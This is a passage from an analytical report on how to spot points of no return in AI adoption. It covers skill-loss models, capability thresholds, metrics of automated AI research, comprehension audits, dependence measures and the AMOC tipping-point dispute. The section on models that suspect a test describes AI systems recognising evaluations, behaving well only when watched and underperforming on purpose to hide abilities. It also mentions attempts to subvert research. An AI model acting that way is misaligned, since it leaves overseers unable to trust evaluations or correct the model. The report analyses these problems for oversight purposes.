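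The simulation's time steps have no fixed length, so it is hard to say whether the predicted collapse is late. Skills in the simulation fade at 0.03 per step. The paper estimates that colonoscopy skills fade at 0.02 per week, which would make each step a week and a half long and the 200 steps almost six years. For pilots' skills, which it estimates fade at 0.002 per month, the same 200 steps would take 250 years.

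The threshold depends on the people as well as the AI. The simulated people start with a skill of about 0.8 and delegate about 10% of their tasks. In a model with two stable outcomes, a population that started with more skill could withstand a more capable AI, so a government could not estimate its own point of no return from an AI's test scores alone.

Each estimate of how fast people forget uses a single measurement. For colonoscopy, Park and colleagues took the 21% relative fall over 12 weeks and calculated a forgetting rate of β = −ln(1 − 0.21)/12, or about 0.02 per week. A straight line would fit the same two points equally well, so the fit can't show whether skill declines steadily or collapses, a limitation they acknowledge. The calculation also leaves out learning, although the Polish doctors were still doing 47% of their examinations without AI.

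Some of the measurements don't suit the way the paper uses them. For pilots, the paper uses a 38% loss of skill over 20 years, which matches the share of pilots who flew the wrong heading in one test (six of 16). On other navigation tasks in that test, the share who made an error ranged from none to 44%. For students, the paper treats a 17% gap as forgetting over four sessions, but the gap was between different groups of pupils and was an average across the exams held in each session. The paper also says the pupils who used the hint-giving chatbot "recovered fully", although they had not lost anything.

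The most extensive test uses mathematics scores from PISA, an international exam for 15-year-olds. Park and colleagues fitted their first equation to 102 results from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, using the spread of the internet as a stand-in for delegation. They compared it with simpler models using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises a model for each extra parameter. A lower BIC is better.

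| Model | Variation explained | Parameters | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | 94.6% | 3 | 521 |
| Exponential decline | 96.1% | 16 | 547 |
| Separate straight line for each country | 98.1% | 30 | 541 |

The rival models fit more closely, but the new one has the best BIC because it uses only three parameters. That advantage may depend on which parameters were counted. The equation also needs a starting skill level for each country, which the three parameters don't include. If the starting levels were taken from each country's first score, they served the same purpose as the 15 country-specific numbers counted for the exponential model. Counting them here too would add 15 × ln 102, or about 69, and raise the new model's BIC to 590, the worst of the three.

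Even a clearly better fit to the PISA data would be little evidence for the threshold, because the fit takes the level of delegation as given and so does not test the second equation, which produces the runaway feedback. Pupils also took the last of these exams before ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022. Schools changed in many other ways over those two decades, and the researchers accept that they cannot show technology caused the decline.

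### How permanent the loss would be

Park and colleagues describe complete dependence as practically irreversible. They state that if people with no skill stopped using AI altogether, they would need about 2,000 time units to get halfway to mastery. With the paper's learning rate of 0.05, that is 100/α. Their own equation gives a much shorter time. When D is zero, the time needed to climb from no skill to a level H is

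t = ln[(H + ε)/(ε(1 − H))] / (α(1 + ε))

For H = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, recovery takes about 4.6/α, or 92 time units. The longer figure assumes learning stays as slow as it was at the start, but in the equation it speeds up as skill returns. Elsewhere, the paper gives a recovery time of 77.8 units. At the simulation's forgetting rate, complete delegation halves a person's skill in about 23 units. Relearning in this model therefore takes about four times as long as forgetting, not almost a hundred times.

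The paper also claims that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries to recover. The PISA fit has a learning rate of only 0.013, and if that is per year, getting from zero to halfway would indeed take about 350 years. But the same fit has a forgetting rate of 0.004, so people would lose only about 4% of their skill in a decade of complete delegation. The claim holds only if the fast forgetting rate from one fit is combined with the slow learning rate from another.

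In the model, dependence lasts because people keep delegating. Someone whose skill has fallen to 0.16 does much worse work than an AI rated 0.90, so they have good reason to keep using it. If a law forced them to stop, they would be halfway to mastery after about 32 time units, but once the law expired, the AI would still be better and delegation would grow again. Whether a hospital or an air force has passed the point of no return would then depend on how much poor work it would accept while its staff relearned, and whether it would keep protecting their practice afterwards.

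Park and colleagues suggest requiring people to do 20% of their tasks without AI, for example on one day a week, and claim that this would preserve most human skill. In their simulation with K at 0.90, this rule raises average skill by 92%, from 0.159 to 0.305, which is still less than a third of full mastery. People would need to do 40% of their tasks without AI to keep average skill just above half of full mastery.

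Real-world evidence is mixed on how much unaided practice is enough to keep a skill. The Polish doctors did almost half of their examinations without AI, and their detection rate fell. The centre that Okumura and colleagues studied also did about half without AI, but its rate did not fall. A trial that randomly assigned different amounts of unaided practice would be more useful than either study.

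People could also spend the time AI saves on learning something else. Park and colleagues tested this with a two-skill version of the model. Total ability rises slightly if people spend all the saved time on the second skill, but it collapses once AI is good at both. This result depends on the same untested feedback as the rest of the model.

### When the teachers have gone

The model treats ε, the ability to learn from nothing, as a constant, but it depends on teachers, training schools and places to practise, all of which can disappear. Park and colleagues recognise that institutions matter and recommend protecting apprenticeships and training programmes, but their equations do not account for experts retiring or schools closing. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* adds that rebuilding lost expertise has to compete for money with AI systems that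 already do the work. In its simulation, human capacity becomes irrecoverable within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with safeguards, though these estimates are speculative.

The loss of teachers could create a point of no return even if every individual could relearn quickly. Suppose a profession whose specialists have 30-year careers stops training new ones because AI does the work well. Training takes six years and needs a working specialist throughout. The last chance to restart it comes 24 years after it stops, when the youngest specialists have six years left. If it restarted later, they would all retire before the new trainees finished.

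The profession might avoid this problem by bringing people back from retirement or hiring from abroad. An institution that stopped using AI for the work might also still use it to teach the skill. AI tutoring would not help if the AI systems were unavailable, which is when people would most need the skill. The deadline would be easy to miss, because in year 24 the profession would still have 200 working specialists, all with decades of experience.

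## Indicators proposed for spotting a threshold in advance

In the example of the profession that stops training newcomers, a government could easily and accurately count both working specialists and people starting training, but only the trainee count would give any warning. It would still find 200 working specialists when the deadline arrived, while the number of people starting training would have dropped to zero 24 years earlier.

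A useful indicator of a point of no return is measurable now and changes early enough for people to act. It should track how hard it would be to reverse course, not only how capable AI has become. It should also be hard to distort, since companies, officials and perhaps AI systems may prefer a particular reading. No indicator proposed so far does well on all four criteria.

### Economic growth

Forecasters often date the arrival of powerful AI by its effect on the economy. Ajeya Cotra, for example, defined transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast if people used it wherever it was profitable. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, argued that growth is a poor signal because the point of no return may come years before growth speeds up.

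Faster growth and a point of no return would both result from AI's abilities, but they might depend on different abilities and follow them after different delays. Suppose AI that can transform the economy appears in year 10 and takes five years to spread through factories and offices. AI that can put one group beyond challenge appears in year 12 and takes a year to do so. The point of no return then comes in year 13 and faster growth in year 15, even though the economically useful AI was invented first. Other dates or delays could reverse the order, and Kokotajlo accepts that growth could come first.

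He gives several reasons to expect the economic delay to be longer. AI has to be cheaper than workers before it can replace millions of them, whereas a political faction might pay $1 million a day to run one brilliant AI adviser. New products need factories and may face regulatory delays. Governments might also keep their best systems for themselves, which would change the balance of power without much affecting output. A misaligned AI might only have to persuade officials to keep ignoring the few people warning about it.

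Kokotajlo's historical example is European colonialism. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, and he thinks people elsewhere could do little by then to change who would dominate the world. Yet growth in world output did not really pick up until about 1850. He warns against relying heavily on this analogy, and later wrote that he takes seriously an objection to it from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano.

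Christiano still expects growth to speed up first. He told Kokotajlo that AI products will take much less time to develop than earlier technologies did, so companies could deploy one widely before a much better version existed. Another reply is that there are far more ways for AI to be economically useful than to cause a point of no return, so some of the useful ones should come first. Kokotajlo answers that a visible acceleration might require automating about 30% of human tasks, and that AI that capable could probably already cause a point of no return. The 30% is a guess, but the two sides would need to estimate that share.

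Matthew Barnett added some evidence for Kokotajlo's view. He quoted the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who report that technologies such as the steam engine and the computer may initially reduce output, because firms have to pay to reorganise before they benefit.

One advantage of growth as an indicator is that statisticians already measure it. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* scores 12 indicators of AI-driven growth every month, including productivity, interest rates and electricity generation. For each, the researchers fit a trend to data up to 2019, hold it flat at its 2010 level and simulate the range of values that chance would produce. They call a reading mild evidence if it reaches the 80th percentile of that range and strong evidence if it reaches the 95th. Two indicators give strong evidence, three give mild evidence and seven are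 neutral, and the researchers see "no decisive evidence of takeoff at present".

That conclusion seems right, because even if the indicators were independent and nothing unusual was happening, five or more of the 12 would reach the 80th percentile about 7% of the time. Related indicators also tend to move together, which raises that chance. The two indicators with strong evidence are capital's share of income and the share of business assets made up of software and research. Both continue long-running upward trends, which the method deliberately counts as evidence.

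The tracker would also be slow to reflect a change because it uses one-year averages. If growth jumped from 2% to 4%, the average would be only 3% six months later. If Kokotajlo is right about the order of events, even an accurate finding that growth is normal would not show that the point of no return is still ahead.

Kokotajlo agreed that using the market value of leading AI companies would be an improvement. Investors pay for profits they expect years from now, so share prices could move long before output does. But prices also respond to interest rates and competition, and governments may still be able to restrain a very profitable AI industry.

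### Capability thresholds

Capability thresholds should give more warning than growth, since a developer can test a model before anyone else uses it. Whether they warn of irreversibility depends on how companies write them. OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* comes closest to doing so, because its criterion is "instantaneous or irremediable" harm. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework uses critical capability levels, at which a model without added safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. But severe harm can be repairable, as when a cyberattack shuts down a power grid for a week.

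Thresholds for automated AI research are less directly tied to irreversibility. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that it is handing a growing share of AI development to AI systems, and that this trend could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which a system designs and develops its own successor without human help. The company could still stop that process while it controlled the computers, but it would have less time to notice that the next model was dangerous. Once a dangerous model exists, nobody can prove to a rival that every copy is gone.

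One of OpenAI's 2025 tests for its highest level of self-improvement is whether AI has let the company produce a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustained that pace for several months. The test closely matches what people fear, but it gives no warning. At that speed, a generation would take about four weeks, so the company could produce roughly three more during three months of confirmation.

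A dispute over Anthropic's progress in 2026 shows how hard it is to tell when a company has crossed such a line. Anthropic said publicly in August that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It let METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall factor might plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own leading indicators.

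METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low, but METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees, and concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before (a factor of 1.97). Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. The range of 1.1 to 2.9 is far wider than the difference between 1.97 and 2, so a company that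 had promised to act at a factor of two could still believe it had not reached that threshold.

Anthropic also controls much of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic said the redacted information could help other developers speed up. That is a good reason, but it would apply to almost any detailed evidence of this kind, so outsiders may never be able to check the most important number.

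Some researchers doubt that anyone can write a good threshold for automated AI research. In a survey of 25 AI researchers by Field, Douglas and Krueger, 14 ranked it as a serious or primary risk. One of the 25 warned that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger. But if a threshold is vague, a company can always argue that it has not reached it.

### How far AI research is automated

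*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics to follow over time rather than a single threshold. Some measure how much of the research AI does. Others are meant to reveal the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. The gap could widen if AI produces more work than people can review, or if researchers who no longer write code lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors.

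For each metric, Chan and colleagues judge how feasible it is to collect and how sensitive the results would be for the company.

| Metric | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| AI's scores on research tasks | High | Low |
| Staff surveys on productivity | High | Low |
| How researchers spend their time | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Defects in AI's work, by level of human review | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
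| Attempts by AI to subvert real research | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| AI's role in high-stakes decisions | Low to moderate | High |

The metrics that companies can most easily collect and share mostly measure capability. Those lower in the table come closer to measuring whether people still have control, and companies have more reason to keep them private. Chan and colleagues suggest confidential reporting to governments, perhaps as totals for the whole industry. That would protect secrets, but an industry total could hide a single company in trouble.

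A metric can even move in the opposite direction to the one expected. Chan and colleagues note that human labour may become more valuable shortly before full automation, because people do the remaining tasks that AI can't. The number of researchers at AI companies might therefore stay high, or rise, until very late, even as AI takes over more of their work. A government that waited for redundancies at these companies could miss the whole transition.

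Staff surveys take little effort but provide weak evidence. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report from February and found that the company had counted one missing survey answer as negative. METR recommended a larger sample and more detailed answer options. It also pointed out that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it, a possibility the company had overlooked in its argument.

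Even a perfect survey would not show how individual productivity affects overall progress, since research also needs computing power and time for experiments to run. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large as the one it observed. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, disputes this, offering a guess that progress would double once staff worked about 5 times as fast, rather than 40 times.

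The choice greatly changes what the same survey implies. If overall progress rises as a fixed power of staff speed, a 4-fold gain in speed makes progress 1.3 times as fast when doubling progress takes a 40-fold gain, and 1.8 times as fast when it takes a 5-fold gain. The higher figure is close to the level Anthropic's public report ruled out.

Anthropic has also published a more direct measure, an estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Claude "leads" work when it completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves the result. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind the estimate. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) points out that a person can approve work in this way without understanding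 it.

Two readings are a weak basis for predicting when the share will reach any particular level. Assuming February's figure was 1%, the share will reach 90% about 15 months after August if it keeps rising by 25 percentage points every six months. If it instead follows the S-shaped curve common for new technologies, with the odds growing by the same factor each month, it will reach 90% five and a half months after August.

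Reaching 90% automation would not in itself be a point of no return. A company could easily reverse it if its researchers could take back the work within a month, but might be stuck at 50% if they had forgotten how to do it. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish measures of automation, but Bodkin and colleagues found that neither has proposed a level that would trigger limits.

### Whether anyone still understands the work

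Bodkin and colleagues propose testing understanding directly through comprehension audits. An independent auditor picks a piece of research, such as a change to how a model is trained, and questions the people responsible for it at short notice. They have to explain its design and behaviour without help from AI. If they can't, work that depends on it stops until they can, and repeated failures lead to wider suspensions.

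The idea builds on Lin and colleagues' argument that human oversight becomes empty below a minimum level of understanding. Staff at AI companies already describe a decline in understanding. The OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam wrote that he and his colleagues were quickly becoming more dependent on the models, and "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Bodkin and colleagues examined leading open-source AI projects and found that people were writing fewer review comments per line as the volume of code grew.

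Among the measures of automated research, human understanding is the most closely tied to reversal, because people will find it hard to repair, replace or run a system without AI if they don't understand it. Understanding alone is not enough, though, since an engineer might be able to explain a training method well but not implement it by hand in a useful amount of time.

The audits would take a manageable amount of work. If 10% of research contributions would fail an audit, auditing 22 chosen at random would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one failure (1 − 0.9²² ≈ 0.9). Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot of this size would take three months, about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's. Nobody has tried one at a frontier company. If every team passed, it would be unclear whether the teams had a good understanding or the questions were too easy.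 Staff might also cram, so they would be given little notice.

### Measures of dependence

Two measures together would show how dependent an institution is on AI that it uses but does not build. Endurance is how long the institution could work without its AI before suffering serious harm, and replacement time is how long it would need to get a substitute working. An institution is dependent, in the sense defined at the start, when its replacement time is longer than its endurance.

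Repeating both measurements could give years of warning. Suppose a hospital can last 200 days without its AI and needs 50 days to replace it. Each year, its endurance falls by 30 days as staff lose practice, and its replacement time grows by 20 days as it connects more equipment to the system. After three years, both will equal 110 days. The hospital's managers would know roughly when dependence would begin and could delay it by training staff or simplifying the connections. Like an estimate of committed emissions, the forecast shows what will happen if managers do nothing.

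Managers would have to measure replacement time both for switching AI suppliers and for giving up AI altogether. An institution that reported only its time to switch suppliers might look safer every year while becoming unable to work without AI.

Institutions could measure endurance now by running exercises without AI. Staff estimates are less reliable. The Pentagon's phase-out of Claude suggests that people close to a system can overestimate how hard it is to remove, while a manager who wants approval for a new system has reason to underestimate it. Neither measure accounts for the losses leaders would accept, so a long replacement time does not by itself put an institution past the point of no return.

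### Silicon Boundaries and clocks

The Oxford Sustainable Finance Group and the research organisation Theia Finance Labs want to apply the idea of a threshold to society as a whole. The Oxford group's *AI could push society past points of no return, new research warns* (2026) introduced their "Silicon Boundaries" in March. The name comes from planetary boundaries, which estimate how far people can disturb natural systems, such as the climate, before risking abrupt or irreversible change. A Silicon Boundary is the point at which AI's contribution to social instability outweighs its benefits. Ben Caldecott, who directs the Oxford group, lists the preconditions at risk as trust between people, working institutions, broad participation in the economy, and physical and mental health.

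A presentation by the Oxford Sustainable Finance Group (2026) lists a preliminary set of nine categories and more than 30 potential boundaries, drawn from workshops and interviews. The researchers have not yet published measurements for them. Indicators and expert scoring are part of a three-year programme that began with the March report, so the boundaries can't yet be used to spot a threshold in advance.

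The definition also combines crossing a boundary with irreversibility, though either can occur without the other. If AI did more harm than good in schools for a year, it would cross a boundary, but schools could then stop using it with little lasting damage. A city could also come to depend permanently on a clearly beneficial AI system without crossing a boundary. The researchers say that crossing a boundary could trigger an irreversible tipping point, but each proposed boundary would need its own evidence of a feedback that makes recovery difficult.

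Jakob Thomä, who runs Theia, stresses that strong regulation and good institutions push the thresholds outwards, so society can absorb more AI, while weak ones bring them closer. Movable thresholds are surely more realistic than fixed ones, but they make the framework hard to test. If AI use passed a published boundary and nothing bad happened, the framework's supporters could say that society had adapted and the boundary had moved. To prevent this, they would have to state beforehand what moves each boundary and by how much.

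Some organisations express the danger as minutes to midnight on a clock. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* has used the best-known example, the Doomsday Clock, since 1947. The Swiss business school IMD started an AI Safety Clock in 2024, initially at 29 minutes to midnight. Experts choose the time based on the news. A minute does not correspond to any amount of risk, money or time, so nobody can check whether a move from 29 minutes to 26 was correct. The clocks measure expert opinion, which may be well informed, but their owners also want to attract attention. An expert who gave a probability for a specific event by a specific date would run a greater risk of being wrong but would give a government more information.

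### Models that suspect a test

Capability thresholds and several of Chan and colleagues' metrics depend on evaluations, in which testers observe how a model handles set tasks. Chan and colleagues warn that frontier models increasingly recognise evaluations and adjust their behaviour, so tests may underestimate how often a model misbehaves in real use. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

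Suppose a developer runs 1,000 tests and the model behaves well in all of them. If the model acts in tests as it would elsewhere, the developer can be 95% confident that it misbehaves less than 0.3% of the time. Now suppose the model classifies 96% of the runs as probable tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other 40 runs show how it behaves when it classifies a situation as real, and from them the developer can be 95% confident only that it misbehaves less than 7.2% of the time in such situations.

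A model that considers that it might be in a test may still behave exactly as it would have otherwise. A model that is also suspicious in real use may behave well there because it thinks it might be in a test. Developers can't easily tell which of these is happening, and more tests of the same kind would not help. A model could also hide an ability by performing badly on purpose, which would lead a developer to think it was further below a capability threshold than it was.

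UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 expert interviews, describes oversight as including tests before release, monitoring during use and investigation of incidents. Records of actual subversion attempts during real work are valuable because they partly avoid the problem of models recognising tests. However, a model that can recognise a test may also be able to avoid leaving a record. These records also become available only after deployment, when it is too late to reconsider publishing the weights.

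Measures of people and institutions don't have this weakness. A model that behaves differently when there are signs of a test can't thereby change how long a hospital can operate with its AI switched off, or whether an engineer can explain a design to an auditor.

### The indicators compared

| Indicator | Can it be measured now? | How much warning? | Tied to irreversibility? | How could it be distorted? |
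|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic growth | Yes | Perhaps none | No | Hard to fake, but other causes affect it |
| Value of AI companies | Yes | More than growth | No, tied to expected profit | Speculation and interest rates |
| Capability thresholds | Partly, with wide margins | Months, if set low enough | Sometimes, through the harms they cover | Companies set and interpret them, and models may recognise tests |
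| Share of AI research that AI leads | Yes, by companies' own estimates | Unclear from two readings | Indirectly | Companies choose the definitions and what to publish |
| Comprehension audits | Not yet tried at a frontier company | Potentially early | Partly, through the ability to take work back | Cramming and easy questions |
| Endurance and replacement time | Partly, through exercises | Potentially years, if repeated | Yes | Volunteers, hidden AI use and managers' interests |
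| Silicon Boundaries | No | Unknown | In theory | Supporters can move a boundary afterwards |
| Expert clocks | Yes, as opinion | Unknown | Only in the experts' judgement | The wish for attention |

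## How well thresholds have been forecast

Nobody has yet used one of these indicators to predict a point of no return in AI and then checked the result. The nearest evidence comes from ecologists and climate scientists, who look for statistical signs that a system is near a tipping point, and from forecasters who predicted what AI would be able to do by dates that have now passed.

### Why recovery slows near a tipping point

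*Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) describes how lakes, fish stocks and climates recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point, a pattern called critical slowing down. Similarly, a nudged ball rolls back more slowly in a shallow bowl than in a steep one, and on a flat surface it doesn't come back.

One of their examples is the equation dx/dt = c(x − a)(x − b). The system rests at a, but if something pushes it past b, x grows without limit. A small disturbance near a dies out at the rate c(b − a). If c is 1 and the two points are 1 apart, half the disturbance is gone after 0.7 time units. If they are only 0.1 apart, that takes 7 units, and once the points meet, the system no longer recovers.

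Scientists can rarely disturb a system as large as an ocean on purpose, but weather and other accidents disturb natural systems constantly. In a system that recovers slowly, each value stays closer to the one before, and the effects of successive shocks accumulate. If each value in a series keeps a fraction k of the last value's distance from normal and then receives a random shock with variance s², the variance of the series is s²/(1 − k²). Raising k from 0.5 to 0.9 raises it from 1.33s² to 5.26s², or about fourfold, even though the shocks are no larger. Researchers therefore look for rising variance and rising autocorrelation, the similarity between neighbouring values.

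*Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011) reports an experiment in which researchers gradually added top predators to a lake over three years and left a neighbouring lake alone for comparison. Warning signs appeared more than a year before the food web had finished changing. This is good evidence that the signs are real, but the last chance to stop the change may have come well before the change was complete.

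There is less evidence that thresholds can be forecast outside experiments. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) cites a large meta-analysis of field data that rarely detected threshold responses, so many ecosystems may have no tipping point to warn about. Scheffer and colleagues point out that the same warning signs can also precede a steep change without a tipping point. Such a change might be easy to reverse, so no one can tell from the signs alone whether they are approaching a point of no return.

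### The dispute over the Atlantic circulation

The best-known attempt to predict a date from these signs concerns the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation (AMOC), a system of currents that carries warm surface water north and returns cold water at depth. In *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023) estimated that the AMOC would reach its tipping point in 2065, with a 95% confidence interval of 2037 to 2109.

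Scientists have measured the circulation continuously only since 2004, so the Ditlevsens used sea surface temperatures from 1870 to 2020 in part of the North Atlantic. They subtracted twice the global average to remove the effect of general warming. They found that variance and autocorrelation had risen above their normal range by about 1970. They then fitted an equation for a system heading steadily towards a tipping point and calculated when the circulation would reach it.

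Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen revised their interval from 2034 to 2128 in a preprint to 2025 to 2095 in the first published version, and then to 2037 to 2109 in a correction. Their estimate also depended on how they prepared the data. When they subtracted the global average only once, as earlier researchers had, the date moved from 2065 to 2123.

Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components*, tested the Ditlevsens' method on artificial data from a system that had no tipping point. The method always produced a tipping date, and a simpler one based on autocorrelation did so about three-quarters of the time. They then applied the Ditlevsens' method to other temperature records and stand-ins for the circulation, and got dates from this century to beyond the year 4700. When they included the uncertainty in the observations,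 the range ran from 2050 to infinity.

The central problem is that the Ditlevsens' equation always contains a tipping point. Morr, Boers and colleagues (2026), in *Extrapolation from historical data cannot reliably predict the time of a potential AMOC collapse*, replaced it with one that allows a tipping point but does not require one. The new equation fitted the record at least as well, and its best fit showed the circulation weakening smoothly without collapsing. They used that fit to simulate 1,000 histories without a collapse, then applied the original method to them. It still predicted collapses, most of them around the middle of this century.

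Morr and colleagues also tested the confidence interval. A 95% interval should contain the true date in 95% of repeated trials, whatever that date is. For one simulated system with a distant tipping point, the original code's interval almost never contained the true date. Removing a contested statistical adjustment widened the interval for the real data to 2042–2834, which still depends on the assumption that a tipping point exists.

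Ben-Yami and colleagues still accept that the circulation has probably become less stable, and say that the data problems weaken this conclusion much less than they weaken any predicted date. *Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point* (2025) finds signs of declining stability in both measurements and climate models, and suggests that the models overstate the circulation's stability. *Probability Estimates of a 21st Century AMOC Collapse* (2024) used data from the South Atlantic and estimated a collapse date of 2050, with an 80% range of 2037 to 2064. This is close to the Ditlevsens' estimate, but the paper acknowledges that the agreement may be a coincidence. However, *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility of future Atlantic overturning changes* notes that none of the models in the IPCC's latest assessment showed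 an abrupt collapse this century, although the IPCC had become less confident in that finding.

Better data might not be enough to forecast a threshold. Boulton, Allison and Lenton (2014), in *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse*, got up to 250 years of warning in a detailed climate model, but only after about 550 years of monitoring. *Anticipating AMOC transitions via deep learning* (2025) examined 50,000 simulated collapses and found that the standard indicators had no skill at predicting a collapse 200 years ahead. Until shortly before the collapse, simulations that would collapse looked much like those that would not.

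### What the method needs, and whether AI provides it

The dispute makes the method's requirements unusually clear, because the critics broke them one at a time to see what went wrong.

| Requirement | AI adoption | Publishing a model's weights |
|---|---|---|
| A stable state with a tipping point at its edge | Possible for skills, but unproven; reversal costs may just rise steadily | No, a single decision changes the situation |
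| Pressure that grows slowly compared with the system's recovery | Doubtful, since models change within months and institutions adjust over years | No, the upload takes minutes |
| Regular small disturbances | Yes, such as outages and staff turnover | None that bear on the decision |
| A long, consistent record of the right quantity | No, chatbots are about four years old and keep changing | No |
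| A predictable trend in the pressure, if the aim is a date | No, abilities can arrive in jumps | No, it depends on a company's plans |
| Past cases on which to check the method | None for society as a whole | Many releases, but no gradual approach to any of them |

The method fails completely for single acts. Scheffer and colleagues treat a shift caused by a sudden large force from outside as a separate case, and the system's earlier behaviour may show no sign of it. Meta could not have predicted from any statistic on LLaMA's use that somebody was about to post the weights. Forecasting a release requires forecasting a decision, and a company's announcements and business plans are better evidence for that than any time series.

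AI adoption is a closer match, but its speed is a serious obstacle to forecasting. In *Predicting tipping points*, Lohmann (2026) simulated a system under rapidly growing pressure and found that the warning signs became clear only long after it had passed its threshold, because the system reacted slowly and still looked normal. A hospital could be in the same position if its AI tools improve every few months while its staff's skills fade over years. Lohmann adds that a system that has just crossed its threshold can stay near its old state for an unpredictable time, and may still return if people reverse the pressure. Passing a tipping point is therefore not quite the same as passing a point of no return, and the interval between them could be the most valuable time to act.

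Some kinds of entrenchment would produce no slowing of recovery. In Arthur's model of competing technologies, the leader's advantage changes at random until it reaches a barrier. The advantage has no normal level to return to, so there is no recovery to measure.

Small rises in autocorrelation also take a lot of data to detect. With n readings, the standard error of an autocorrelation k is roughly √((1 − k²)/n). The Ditlevsens count a change as detected if it exceeds about twice the sum of the standard errors before and after it. By that rule, detecting a rise from 0.5 to 0.9 takes 43 readings in each period, or about seven years of monthly figures in total. A rise from 0.5 to 0.6 would take about 1,100 readings in each period, or more than 180 years of monthly figures in total.

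Lohmann describes a further difficulty as a catch-22. The method is appealing because it needs no detailed model of the system. But a confirmed slowdown could precede either a minor reorganisation or a disaster, and finding out which takes the detailed model that the method was supposed to replace. A company that saw its teams recovering more slowly from AI outages would still have to work out why.

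Scheffer and colleagues suggest directly measuring recovery after small, deliberate disturbances that are too weak to cause the collapse. Institutions could do this during exercises without AI. If a unit clears the backlog from a one-day shutdown in two days this year and five days next year, its managers have learned that recovery is slowing, without 550 years of monitoring. That would be useful to know, even though it wouldn't tell them when the unit will reach a point of no return.

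### Predictions of what AI would be able to do

Forecasts of AI abilities are easier to check because many name a test and a deadline. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) brought together 169 experts and superforecasters (people who had done exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests) for a tournament on threats to humanity. By mid-2025, 38 of the short-term questions had answers, and FRI's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups had done about equally well overall.

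The forecasters did less well on AI. According to FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, language models scored much higher than participants had expected on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, which test mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Both superforecasters and domain experts underestimated progress, but the superforecasters underestimated it more.

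A later study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. One question was when AI would match a top team of virologists at solving practical laboratory problems, and the median answer was after 2030. The researchers then tested human teams to establish the top score and found that existing models had already reached it.

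The institute's monthly panel had a similar experience in 2026, when it forecast METR's time horizon. This is the length of software task that AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) shows that more than four-fifths of the rise experts expected by December had happened in 18 days. Some of this was a delay in measurement, because trusted organisations had been using the preview since April, but a government that relied on the published figure would have learned of the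 rise just as late.

These errors all run in the same direction, but moving every forecast earlier in response calls for caution. A prediction of "after 2030" can be proved too late before 2030, but nobody can show that it was too early until then. Suppose forecasters expect ten abilities to arrive in 2030, and they arrive one a year from 2026 to 2035. The forecasts are about right on average, but anyone who checked at the end of 2026 would see only one resolved case and conclude that forecasters underestimate AI. The 2022 tournament avoids much of this bias because its questions had fixed deadlines, so it is better evidence of a real tendency to underestimate AI than the virology result is.

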